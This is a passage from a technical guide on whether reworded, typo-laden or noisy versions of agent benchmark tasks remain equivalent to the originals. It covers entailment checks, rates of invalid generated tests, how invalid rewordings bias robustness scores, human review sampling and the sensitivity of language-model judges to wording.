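Models may also do better with text that resembles their own, much as models that grade answers tend to favor their own writing. If so, GPT-5 should have gained the most from paraphrases by an older OpenAI model, but it lost the most. This counts against a simple preference for text from the same model family, although GPT-5's unusually uniform losses make its results weak evidence either way.

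A paraphrase can also make a task easier by including part of the solution. One published rewording of the Eiffel Tower question already names France and Paris, so the agent only has to find the population.

The naturalistic prompt discourages standard phrasing by calling for typos and fragments. That may be one reason rewording lowers performance more on GAIA than paraphrasing does in *Brittlebench*, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it. The reworded tasks are still one model's imitation of a hurried person. The prompt includes "pls", "thx" and "w/" as examples, so the five versions of a task may resemble each other more than requests from five customers would.

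A tester could measure how much the generator affects the results by asking people to reword a sample of the same tasks and running the agent on both sets. If the agent does worse on the human versions, and those versions still describe the same tasks, the model-written ones overstate its robustness. Using a second model instead of people costs less and can reveal quirks of the first, but both models may smooth the language in the same way.

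## When two versions of a task are equivalent

Two versions of an agent task are equivalent if they have the same acceptable outcomes and give the agent the same information to work with. Only then can a tester keep the original answer key and read a lower score as a weakness of the agent. A reworded task has to meet four conditions:

1. The same final states count as success. On a question-answering benchmark such as GAIA, the final state is simply the answer.
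2. Every fact and constraint that the agent needs is still there, with the same force. A wish stays a wish, and a demand stays a demand.
3. The new version adds nothing that does part of the work.
4. The same scoring applies. If the new version is so vague that a good agent would stop and ask, a scorer that expects a booking will wrongly fail it.

A rewording can change every word of Mia Li's request, as long as a reservation for her on the $255 evening connection is still the only correct result and she still gives the agent the information it needs to reach that result.

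### Equivalent end states

In *ReliabilityBench* (2025), Gupta gives a formal version of this idea for agents that handle scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A task has four parts:

τ = (*d*, *S*₀, *T*, *v*)

Here *d* is the description, *S*₀ is the starting state of the environment and *T* is the set of tools. The verifier *v* looks at the starting and final states and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A rewording φ turns *d* into a new description, φ(*d*). If the agent ends in state *S*f with the original and *S*′f with the rewording, the usual requirement is:

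*v*(*S*f, *S*₀) = *v*(*S*′f, *S*₀)

Gupta calls this an action metamorphic relation. The agent can take different steps and phrase its replies differently in the two runs. The 2026 survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* also describes text comparison as inadequate for agents that book flights or operate web pages. However, comparing end states doesn't measure efficiency, so an agent that makes thirty calls when four would be enough still passes.

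The equation describes how a good agent should behave, on the assumption that the rewording left the task alone. To write that assumption down, let *A*(*d*, *S*₀) be the set of final states that the person who wrote *d* would accept. The two descriptions have the same acceptable outcomes if:

*A*(*d*, *S*₀) = *A*(φ(*d*), *S*₀)

Gupta's equation doesn't check this, and it also holds when both runs fail.

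One of Gupta's sample tasks is to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris. The database has one flight at 500 and another at 300, and the verifier checks that Bob has a confirmed reservation on the 300 one. If a rewording drops the word "cheapest", either flight satisfies the request, but the verifier still accepts only the cheaper one.

The verifier can also be too lenient. As printed, it would pass an agent that booked Bob on both flights, so a request for both flights would seem equivalent to a request for the cheapest. τ-bench compares the whole database and would catch the extra booking. Because the verifier may check only some of what matters, a tester should ask which outcomes the customer would accept.

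### Similar wording

The requests "nothing before 11 a.m." and "nothing after 11 a.m." differ by one word but lead to different flights. Automatic similarity measures can miss such differences. A common one takes the cosine of two sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. The cosine is close to 1 when the texts are closely related, as these two are.

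Li, Tan and colleagues reworded instructions for a robot arm in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026). One candidate rewording told the arm to drop an object instead of placing it, yet its cosine similarity to the original was 0.93. A set of conversational rewordings that passed their checks averaged only 0.81. A similarity cutoff high enough to exclude the "drop" instruction would also have excluded a typical conversational rewording.

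Equivalent instructions can be worded quite differently. In one task, a robot must pick up a black bowl and place it on a plate. One rewording never mentions picking anything up. It starts with the plate and describes it as where the bowl "needs to go", so the robot still has to put the bowl on the plate.

Li and colleagues count two instructions as equivalent only if a competent robot would have to do the same thing in every situation. A rewording can't drop a color or a location, and it can't specify a speed or which hand to use if the original doesn't. It also can't clear up an ambiguity, because that would remove a decision the agent has to make. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses similar rules for math problems, where a paraphrase must keep every number and add or remove no constraint, entity or unit.

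Breaking these rules can noticeably change a result. One of the robotics researchers read 240 rewordings that a language model had approved and judged that 78 of them changed the task. On the set of tasks where success depended entirely on the instruction, the task-changing rewordings lowered the success rate of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, by 55.8 percentage points. The equivalent ones lowered it by 31.8 points. With both kinds included, the drop was 36.8 points, about five of which came from the invalid rewordings. OpenVLA would still have been clearly fragile without them, though these figures rely on one person's labels.

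### Entailment in both directions

Equivalent instructions entail each other. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. One instruction entails another if anyone who does everything in the first has also done everything in the second.

Suppose a customer asks for an economy seat and no insurance. A rewording that omits the insurance condition still follows from the original, because anyone who carries out the full request also carries out the shorter one. A check that runs only from the original to the rewording would therefore miss the omission. A rewording that adds an aisle seat entails the original, but the original doesn't entail it, so a check that runs only from the rewording to the original would miss the addition.

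The two errors affect scores differently. A lost constraint enlarges the set of acceptable outcomes, which can cause false alarms, while an added constraint shrinks it. If the original task had only one correct outcome, the added constraint either rules it out, which makes the task impossible, or still allows it and may make it easier to find.

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, turn the two-way requirement into a score for their tests of text classifiers. A separate language model estimates the probability *P* that one text entails the other, and the score is the lower of the two estimates:

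score(*x*, *x*′) = min(*P*(*x* entails *x*′), *P*(*x*′ entails *x*))

Taking the lower value prevents a strong result in one direction from hiding a weak one in the other.

One of their examples changes "superb" acting to "good" acting and scores 0.74. Good acting need not be superb, so the second version is weaker. That doesn't matter when a classifier only has to tell praise from criticism, but the same weakening in an agent task could turn "the cheapest flight" into "a cheap flight" and change which flight the agent books.

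Another example adds the word "terrible" to a sentence that praises a film's fresh perspective. The altered sentence scores 0.65 for entailment, although the original does not imply that the perspective is terrible. The score is a model's estimate and can be badly wrong.

A rewording can make a task easier even if the two versions entail each other perfectly. Anyone who knows where the Eiffel Tower stands will agree that a question about Paris has the same answer when it calls the city "the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands". The version that names Paris is easier because it takes fewer steps to answer.

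### The rewordings in the Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues show three naturalistic rewordings of their question, which asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, based on the most recent census data.

| Rewording | What changed | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?", with "most recent census" in brackets | Only the style | Yes |
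| Asks about "the capital city where eiffel tower is" | The country is gone, so the agent can go straight from the tower to its city | No, although the answer is the same |
| Places the tower in France and asks about Paris, using "recent census data" | Two steps are gone, and "recent" need not mean the latest | No |

The second version has the right answer only because the tower is in the capital. The same edit would turn a question about a landmark in Lyon into nonsense.

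The third version removes steps that are trivial for a current model, so it probably raises scores only slightly. In a question about an obscure building, the same kind of hint could remove most of the work. The change to "recent" could lower scores, because an agent might reasonably use an older census and give a number that GAIA's strict scoring rejects.

The airline example comes from the strong setting, and one of its two rewordings changes four details.

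| Original | Rewording | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| "3 checked bags" | "a few bags with me", three in total | One could be a carry-on, which may change the fee |
| "would like to depart after 11 AM" | "nothing before 11 AM please" | A preference becomes a demand |
| "I prefer economy class" | "Economy is fine" | The preference becomes weaker |
| No travel insurance | No "add-ons like insurance" | The refusal now covers other extras |

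Mia Li's gold membership gives her three free bags, so a carry-on wouldn't change her fee. But the reservation also records the number of bags, and a different number would fail the end-state check.

Whether the change in departure time matters depends on the available flights. The cheapest connection costs $204 and leaves at 7 a.m. If Mia only prefers to leave after 11, the agent could reasonably offer her this flight, and she might accept it to save $51. If she insists on leaving after 11, the agent should book the $255 flight. If the database had no early flights, both versions would lead to the same booking.

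Equivalence therefore depends on the starting state as well as the wording, which is why the formal definition includes *S*₀. The robotics rule is stricter, because both versions must require the same behavior in every situation. That makes it safer for rewordings that a tester stores and reuses with other data.

The other airline rewording is closer to the original. It keeps three checked bags and a mild preference for a later departure, but turns the preference for economy into an instruction.

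These five examples show that GPT-4o can change a task even when its prompt tells it to keep the meaning. Some of the changes would raise an agent's score and others would lower it, so the overall bias could be in either direction. The examples can't show how many of the study's rewordings are invalid, and the published scores don't use the strong setting.

### Common kinds of change

Some changes are usually safe, some are safe only under certain conditions, and others always create a different task.

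| Change | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Usually equivalent | The new word means the same in this setting |
| Reordering | Usually equivalent | The original order did not express a sequence or a priority |
| Relative dates | Conditional | The agent knows today's date |
| Typos | Conditional | Names, codes and numbers remain intact |
| Irrelevant additions | Conditional | They contain no new request and no useful hint |
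| Mid-task corrections | Conditional | The final request is the same, and the agent can still undo anything it has done |
| Ambiguity | Not equivalent | The agent should now ask a question |
| Contradiction | Not equivalent | No outcome is right until the user decides |

Synonyms are riskiest when they replace the name of a thing. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), reviewers accepted 319 of 328 rewordings as the same task. None of the 328 changed the action or the goal, and the remaining risk was in the choice of words. The robotics results also suggest that names matter. Rewordings that kept every object's name lowered the score of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, by 10.4 percentage points. In LIBERO-Para, an earlier test on the same tasks, rewordings lowered it by about 33 points, and the LIBERO-Para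 paper attributes most of that drop to new words for objects.

**Reordering** a list of independent requests doesn't change the task. Reordering Mia's payment instructions could, because she wants to use the certificate first and put only the rest on her card.

Relative dates such as "tomorrow", which Gupta includes among the perturbations, have a clear meaning only if the current date is known. In Iannillo's tests, some models without a date tool assumed the year was 2023. A stored rewording that contains "tomorrow" also changes meaning if the tester reruns it a week later without keeping the test's date fixed.

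**Typos** do the most harm in names and codes. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can copy a misspelled name into a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

Their results also show why the definition has to cover everything the agent reads, including tool descriptions. Across 21 models, typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5%, while misleading information about tools lowered it by roughly 40%. In the second case, the user's request stayed the same, but the information meant to help the agent choose the right tool was misleading. That breaks the second condition, so the 40% drop doesn't measure sensitivity to a harmless change.

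**Mid-task corrections** can make a task harder even when the final request is the same. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), agents scored 0.469 when users revised their requests over several turns, and 0.734 in a control with the same number of turns, where users gave the final request at the start and then only confirmed it. Conversation length therefore explains little of the loss. When users revised their requests, agents also had to discard outdated details, which the original task didn't require.

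Making a task ambiguous changes the correct response. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) includes requests that could refer to either of two available steps. The agent should carry out neither and ask which one the user meant, so any booking counts as an error. Tasks with contradictory demands need similar scoring, because the user has to choose between the demands.

A score that mixes these changes is hard to interpret. At Gupta's medium level, a task can contain synonyms, new date formats, reordering, distractions, corrections and paraphrases. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% at this level, which is 14 more failures in 160 runs. Gupta attributes the drop to paraphrasing, but distractions or corrections could have caused much of it.

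### Solvable tasks

A weaker requirement is that the changed task still be solvable. The user can be vague or wander off the subject, and a tool can return poor data, as long as an agent could still succeed. *AgentNoiseBench* uses this standard in its tests of 24 models.

The noise types come from problems that were both common and damaging in a large collection of conversations between users and agents. The five types of user noise are ambiguity, inconsistency, redundant information, changes of topic, and questions that test the limits of what the agent knows. The five types of tool noise are failed calls and results that are incomplete, wrong, misleading, or padded with useless data.

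A language model then writes the noise. Its prompt, θ, is the solution to an optimization problem:

maximize *L*(*A*ref, *G*(*x*; θ)), subject to *G*(*x*; θ) being solvable

Here *x* is a user message or a tool result, *G*(*x*; θ) is the noisy version, and *L* is the resulting loss in performance for a reference agent, *A*ref, such as OpenAI's o3. The researchers adjust only the prompt, then use the final prompt for every model, so no model gets noise tailored to its weaknesses.

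The table gives success rates for four models, all with reasoning turned on, on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

| Model | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.2 keeps 89% of its success rate under user noise and 75% under tool noise. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy drops by an average of 20.8%. o3 loses very little under user noise, although it is the paper's example of the agent that the noise should hurt. o3 may be good at handling such messages, but the search for damaging prompts may also have been less effective than intended.

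In the printed examples, the three noisy versions are all close to equivalent to the clean one, which shows that the noise labels can fit loosely. In the clean version, a customer asks exactly how many suitcases the reservation allows. The "ambiguous" version leaves out "exactly" and "with my reservation", but a good agent would still look up the booking. In the "inconsistent" version, the customer thinks the limit is one or three and asks which is correct. The customer is unsure but doesn't contradict themselves, and the answer is the same. The redundant version repeats the question.

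The other two add work, since one customer also asks about meals and seats, and another asks whether an extra suitcase would be acceptable and how to avoid the fee. To separate equivalent tasks from merely solvable ones, a tester has to read each message, because the noise type doesn't determine which kind a task is.

A solvable task can also be easier than the original. On delivery tasks with redundant user information, success rates rose from 39% to 56% for o3 and from 47% to 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. The repetition may have helped the models notice details they otherwise missed, or the generator may have added useful information, and the solvability rule doesn't exclude either possibility.

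The results for single noise types are weak evidence. On the airline tasks, each of the 16 models in the breakdown has exactly the same score with and without questions that probe the agent's limits, which would be very unlikely if the researchers ran the two conditions separately. The airline scores under user noise are also all multiples of 1/48, which is consistent with only 12 tasks run four times each.

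### What each standard allows a tester to conclude

If two versions of a task are equivalent and the score falls by more than run-to-run variation can explain, the agent is sensitive to a change that should not matter. A drop is harder to interpret when the changed task is still solvable but not equivalent to the original, because a careful person might do worse on it too. Testing people on the same noisy tasks would help separate the difficulty of the task from the weakness of the agent. Comparisons between agents are fair without this step if all of them face the same noise.

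A high score on equivalent tasks is also ambiguous, because an agent that ignores the instruction won't be sensitive to its wording. On one set of ten robot tasks, rewording lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 1.6 points. Li and colleagues then gave it the instruction for a different task in the same scene. It still completed the original task in 96.4% of runs, compared with 98.0% with the correct instruction. It was evidently inferring the task from the scene. An equivalence test therefore also needs tasks whose meaning changes, to check that the agent notices. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) includes such a control alongside seven changes that preserve meaning.

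There is a good case for a harder test that doesn't require strict equivalence, because a strict test leaves out the vague and contradictory requests that real customers make. An airline choosing an agent needs to know how it handles these requests, even if it's unclear how much of a failure is due to the agent and how much to the request. Harder tasks can also separate agents that all score close to 1 on an easier test.

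The size of the drop in accuracy depends on how the tester chooses the noise. *AgentNoiseBench* looks for the most damaging noise, so its 20.8% drop is not an estimate of how much accuracy an agent would lose with ordinary users. To estimate that, a tester would need to sample noise that is as frequent and as severe as it is in ordinary use.

A tester can run both equivalent and noisy tasks but should report their results separately. The equivalent tasks can use the original answer key, and their results can be used to calculate the robustness ratio. Each noisy task needs its own definition of success, and the simulated customer must be able to answer questions. If Mia forgets to give her travel date, the agent should get credit for asking, and a guess should count as an error even if the agent guesses the correct date, 20 May.

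## Reviewing the generator and its samples

GPT-4o's rewordings showed that a generator can change a task's meaning even when told to preserve it. So a tester has to estimate how many of the generated tasks are invalid, remove those that a check can find, and work out how far the rest could distort the score. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from tests of language models on short texts, not from tests of agents.

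### How often generated tests are wrong

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, examined the word-substitution tools of that time. Four tools altered 8,000 texts for tasks such as rating a film review as positive or negative, and assumed that the right answer stayed the same. They reported 3,262 errors in the language software under test. Huang and colleagues took 500 of these and had three people do the task on each altered text. In 44% of cases the people disagreed with the stored answer, so the reported error was a false alarm. One tool had turned "a frustrating patchwork" into "a sparkling patchwork" and still expected a negative rating. (The paper gives 1,435 as the number of real errors, but that is 44% of 3,262, so it must be the number of false alarms. About 1,830 errors would be real.)

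Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, found a similar rate with newer models. They ran about 560,000 tests of 36 metamorphic relations on three language models, then read 967 of the reported violations and confirmed 62%. The other 38% were false alarms, most often because the input had changed too much or too little. One typo generator turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Many of the other false alarms occurred because the program compared answers incorrectly, for example by failing to recognize that two differently worded answers both meant "unknown".

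Romanou and colleagues, by contrast, report that 99.8% of the altered questions they judged in *Brittlebench* kept all the crucial information.

| Study | What was checked | Who decided | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 500 reported errors from word-substitution tools | Three crowd workers per question | 44% |
| Cho and colleagues | 967 reported violations of 36 relations | The authors | 38% |
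| Romanou and colleagues | 2,400 questions with typos or with dropped, merged or split words | GPT-5 | 0.2% |

Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. The two high rates are shares of reported failures, while the low one is a share of all samples. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rewordings are invalid and the agent fails all of them, along with 5% of the 980 valid ones, which is 49. Then 20 of its 69 failures, or 29%, are false alarms, although only 2% of the rewordings are invalid.

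The kind of change matters too. A typo seldom reverses the meaning of a question, but swapping one adjective for another easily can. Some of the 2022 tools also searched for the substitution most likely to change the software's answer, which tends to find words that also change the right answer. The 99.8% covers only the four word-level changes in the table, not GPT-4o's paraphrases.

The studies also used different criteria. A film review can lose many details and keep its label because there are only two possible labels, while an agent task can go wrong in more ways. Generators now write much better than the tools of 2022, but about a third of the rewordings that a researcher checked in the 2026 robot-arm study still changed the task.

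The 99.8% figure may be too high. Three experts labelled some of the same questions, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs in 94.0% of cases. GPT-5 flagged a problem in only 5 of its 2,400 questions. If it flagged problems as rarely in the experts' sample, nearly all the disagreements must be questions that only the experts considered damaged. The damaged share would then be about 6% rather than 0.2%.

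Rerunning a test doesn't expose an invalid input, because a damaged question is damaged in every run. Cho and colleagues ran the failing tests ten times in total. Of the false alarms caused by a bad input, 46% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults they had confirmed by hand. A failure that recurs every time may therefore be a reason to reread the question.

### What invalid rewordings do to the score

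Suppose that 10% of the rewordings lose a fact that the agent needs, and that every agent fails those. A perfectly robust agent would then score 0.90. More generally, if *q* is the share of rewordings that no agent can pass, and these are spread evenly over the tasks, then:

measured ratio = (1 − *q*) × true ratio

On Princeton's dashboard, the 15 agents range from 0.84 to 0.99 on overall robustness. Rewording is one of three parts of that score, so an error of 0.10 in the rewording part would change the overall score by about 0.03, or about a fifth of the range.

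The published scores also imply that at most about 9% of the reworded GAIA questions are impossible, because GPT-5.5 keeps 91% of its accuracy on them. This limit ignores run-to-run variation and holds at least for questions that GPT-5.5 normally answers correctly. If the share were 9%, GPT-5.5's true ratio of reworded to original accuracy would be 1.00, and GPT-5.2's would rise from 0.73 to 0.80. The average for all 15 agents would rise from 0.82 to 0.90, so impossible rewordings would account for nearly half of the apparent loss. One weak agent has a perfect rewording score, which suggests that the true share is lower.

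All the agents get the same stored rewordings, so impossible tasks among them should affect the agents' scores much more than their ranking. In this example, GPT-5.5 stays well ahead of GPT-5.2. The ranking could still change if the impossible tasks affect agents differently, for instance if one agent guesses a missing detail correctly and another asks for it.

Invalid rewordings can also hide a weakness. An agent that correctly answers 60% of the original questions and has a true ratio of 0.80 should correctly answer 48% after rewording. If 10% of the rewordings give away the answer, the agent gets all of those right and 48% of the rest, or 53.2% in total, which raises its measured ratio to 0.89. A set that contains both impossible and giveaway questions could produce a plausible average even though many of its items are invalid.

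### Three questions about each sample

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, divide the validity of a generated test into three questions. *SANE* generates tests for language models that grade text, but the same questions apply to agent tasks:

1. Does the recipe fit the purpose of the test? A recipe is a general instruction for making a change, together with the expected result.
2. Does the sample carry out the recipe?
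3. Does the expected relation hold for this particular sample?

A recipe is invalid if it adds a request for an aisle seat but expects the reservation to stay the same, because the new request should change the booking. A recipe can also be valid for one task but not another. Cho and colleagues point out that replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings doesn't change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may raise its rating.

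If the recipe asks for casual wording and GPT-4o returns Mia Li's instruction almost unchanged, the sample fails the second question. This makes the test too easy but doesn't cause a false alarm. A sample can follow a good recipe and still fail the third question. For example, a sample that uses a relative date fails if the agent doesn't know today's date.

Ludwick and Hsiao compared their system with the Judge Reliability Harness, which uses a fixed library of human-written recipes. Claude Opus 5 generated the tests for both. GPT-5.2 answered each question three times independently, and the majority answer was used.

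| Question | *SANE* | Fixed library |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe fits | 81.2% | 71.4% |
| The sample carries it out, if the recipe fits | 70.8% | 86.0% |
| The relation holds, if both are true | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| All three | 56.8% | 60.6% |

The last row is the product of the other three, apart from rounding. Most of the invalid cases in *SANE* come from samples that don't carry out their recipe, so better recipes alone would not fix the problem. With separate figures, the tester can see whether to write a new instruction because the recipe doesn't fit, or just regenerate a bad sample from a good recipe.

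These percentages are based on GPT-5.2's labels, and nobody labelled the cases by hand. The 98.7% in particular could be too high, because the same model call decided both whether the sample followed the recipe and whether the relation held. A yes on the first question may make a yes on the second more likely.

A valid test can still be uninformative. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models by how often they passed the valid tests of faithfulness (whether a summary sticks to its source) and compared this ranking with one based on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.85 for *SANE* and 0.10 for the fixed library, even though a slightly larger share of the library's cases were valid. The library's tests were often too easy to separate good models from bad ones. Part of the difference may also be due to chance, because the comparison used only 55 valid cases from the library and 165 from *SANE*.

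### Automatic checks

The check that takes the least effort compares names, numbers and dates. A program extracts them from both versions of the task, converts them to a standard form and flags anything missing or new. For Mia Li's request, it would look for New York, Seattle, 20 May, 11 a.m. and three bags, and it would need to treat "nyc" as New York. This check reliably catches a lost date but not a changed relation, such as "after" in place of "before".

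The program should therefore also check for changes to small words that carry logic, such as "not", "only", "before" and "at least". GPT-5 found five questions in *Brittlebench* that such changes had damaged. Some had lost words such as "of" or "to" between two quantities, and others had a broken phrase such as "greater than". Romanou and colleagues also stopped their typo generator from changing equations, which is better than finding the damage afterwards.

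The next check is two-way entailment. Chen and Besenk used 297 texts to compare their entailment filter with crowd workers' judgments of whether an altered text kept its original label.

| Filter's decision | Label kept | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 179 | 10 |
| Rejected | 66 | 42 |

Filtering lowered the share of invalid texts from 17.5% to 5.3%, but it also removed 66 of the 245 valid texts (27%). Chen and Besenk accept this loss because avoiding false alarms matters more to them than keeping every sample. The loss is more serious for a robustness test, because the filter may be more likely to keep rewordings that are close to the original, which would make the test easier than intended.

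Filtering can greatly change a result. When a tool deleted the most influential word from film reviews, a small classifier called DistilBERT changed its answer in 17.57% of cases. After filtering for meaning and fluency, the figure fell to 1.71%. The classifier was much less fragile than it first appeared, but the drop doesn't measure the number of false alarms, because the filter also rejects many good texts.

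Chen and Besenk accept any text that scores above 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose this cutoff by looking at how many failures survived at each value, not from human labels. Agent tasks would need a stricter cutoff, because the change from "superb" to "good" passes easily and a similar weakening of "the cheapest flight" probably would too. Testers should choose the cutoff using labelled examples of the tasks they are testing. The fluency filter is unsuitable for rewordings that imitate hurried typing, because it would remove the typos and fragments that the test needs.

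A language-model judge can check what rules and entailment scores miss. It should get both versions of the task along with the data the agent will use, such as the list of flights. Specific questions work better than a request for a general score:

- Is a fact or constraint missing?
- Is there a new one?
- Has a preference become a demand, or the reverse?
- Does the new version give away a step?

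Three AI experts rated the quality of the *Brittlebench* paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. But a paraphrase can get a 4 for good wording and still be missing a condition from the original task. GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, also rated them, and its ratings correlated only moderately with the experts' (rank correlation 0.45). It is better to use a different model as the judge, because the generator may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes.

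### Drawing a sample for people to review

The automatic checks all make mistakes, so people have to label a random sample of the rewordings that pass them. If 3% of the rewordings were invalid, a random sample of 100 would contain no invalid ones about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). Finding none in 100 therefore rules out only rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. A 3% rate would mean more than 20 invalid rewordings among Princeton's 825 for GAIA. To lower the limit to 1%, the tester would have to review about 300 and find no invalid ones.

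The sample should include every kind of change and every benchmark, because errors cluster. The five damaged questions in *Brittlebench* came from two of the six benchmarks and two of the four kinds of change. Rewordings of the same task also tend to share defects, for example when the original is easy to misread, so one rewording from each of a hundred tasks is more informative than five from each of twenty.

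Reviewers need to see passes as well as failures. If they look only at failures and delete the invalid ones, the score can only rise, and rewordings that give away the answer stay in the test. Reading every failure still helps to find out what went wrong, but it can't provide the overall error rate. Reviewers should remove an invalid rewording for every agent, including those that passed it.

Sampling reported failures equally from each category has a similar drawback. Cho and colleagues picked three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed often. This gives a good overview of the relations, but their 62% is not an estimate for all the violations in the study. Weighting each group by its number of violations could correct for this.

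Reviewers should not know how the agents did, because someone who knows that a strong agent failed a task may look harder for a flaw in it. They should also work separately before discussing disagreements, as the reviewers of SSCBench did. Planted errors help show whether reviewers are paying attention. Romanou and colleagues mixed deliberately poor paraphrases into about 5% of their sample, and Chen and Besenk discarded 8 of 92 submissions because the workers failed an attention check.

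Having people do the task themselves, as Huang and colleagues did, may be the most useful way to review reworded agent tasks. A reviewer would get the reworded request and the list of flights, but not the original request, and write down every booking the customer should accept. If the list differs from the stored answer, the rewording is suspect. Comparing the two texts is faster, but a reviewer who has just read "after 11 a.m." in the original can easily miss that the rewording omits it. The reviewer should also do some original tasks in the same way, because the stored answers may have been wrong from the start.

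### Checking what the agent received

On τ-bench, a reworded instruction reaches the agent only through what the simulated customer says, so a valid rewording doesn't guarantee a valid test. If Mia Li's instruction includes "nothing before 11am" and the simulated customer never mentions it, the agent lacks a constraint that the reviewers saw.

The tester should therefore review a sample of full conversations and check whether the customer gave each necessary fact, answered the agent's questions correctly and stayed within the instruction. The reviewer can do this without seeing the outcome. Clean runs need the same review because the customer can make mistakes there too, and these mistakes lower the ratio only if they are more frequent after rewording.

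For questions without a simulated customer, reviewers should compare the stored text with the exact message sent to the model, because the scaffold might cut off a long question or add an instruction. For faults, they should check the tool result that reached the agent rather than the entry in the injector's plan.

### Why the judge needs checking too

A language-model judge is itself sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge received an item twice with one instruction, then twice with a reworded one. The repeats show how often its judgment changes even when the wording stays the same, and the study subtracts that from the effect measured with the new wording.

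| Task for the judge | Average agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five-point ratings to high or low, the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. This is a good reason to ask the judge whether a constraint is missing rather than for a similarity score. But part of the improvement is only apparent, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show a drop in the judge's confidence unless the answer changes.

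Stability doesn't show that a judge is accurate either. A judge that approves every rewording is perfectly stable, and its verdicts would match people's 94% of the time if 6% of the rewordings were invalid. A tester should therefore report how many of the known bad samples the judge catches. Chen and Besenk's entailment filter, for example, caught 42 of 52 (81%).

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a much larger effect of wording. They gave five models five versions of each judging instruction, across 12 datasets, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers. Agreement across five runs with the same instruction was 0.89. Across the different wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the main table and 0.24 by another calculation in the paper. Human annotators who worked from these different wordings reached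 0.80.

The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because their methods and models differ. *JudgeSense* counts how often two answers match, while the second study uses kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and calculates it across five versions at once. Many of the second study's judgments also use five- or ten-point scales, and most of its models are older.

Some of the disagreement may also be legitimate. When people rated whether the paired instructions asked for the same evaluation, the average score was 76 out of 100. In one published pair, the first version asks whether a response is "understandable" and the second asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A difficult response can be understandable without being easy, so a careful judge could answer yes to the first and no to the second. Similarity scores would not have revealed this, because the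 versions had an average embedding similarity of 0.93 and higher similarity did not go with better agreement.

Combining the answers to several wordings of a question made the judges more consistent. Subasic and colleagues also tested a method that used extra wordings selectively, which kept 86% of the benefit at about twice the cost of a single judgment, compared with five times for the full set. A simple version for reviewing agent tasks is to ask each question in two or three ways and send any disagreement to a person.

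Testers should check the judge in the software that will run it. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent program that sent the items in batches. On coherence, the judge's agreement with itself was 99.8% when run directly but 68.4% through the agent program. The measured drop in agreement from rewording was also smaller through the agent program, at 12.4 points instead of 20.6, but only because agreement was already much lower before the rewording.

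In an earlier, withdrawn version of *JudgeSense*, one instruction asked whether a response contained errors while the others asked whether it was accurate. "Yes" therefore meant opposite things, and a judge that answered both correctly appeared to contradict itself. Every judge seemed inconsistent at almost the same rate, which was a clue that the instructions were at fault. Similarly, if strong and weak agents all fail the reworded version of a task they normally complete, the tester should check the rewording first.

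### What to store and when to review again

Another researcher can repeat the review only if the tester keeps the material behind it.

| Record | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| The generator's exact model version and the date | A provider may change the model behind a name |
| The full prompt, temperature and other settings | Small changes can alter what the generator leaves out |
| Random seeds | They help to reproduce a run, if the model accepts them |
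| Every output, linked to its original task | Only the stored text guarantees the same test next time |
| Every rejection, with the check and the reason | Rejections show how the filters changed the test |
| Each reviewer's labels before discussion | They show how far the reviewers agreed |
| The messages and tool results the agent received | They may differ from the generated text |

Seeds are the least dependable of these. The model that Cho and colleagues used for their more complex rewordings didn't accept a seed, so running the same prompt again could produce different text. Rejected samples are worth keeping because they can show whether filtering has skewed the set. If a filter removes most of the rewordings of long tasks, for example, the remaining set no longer represents the benchmark.

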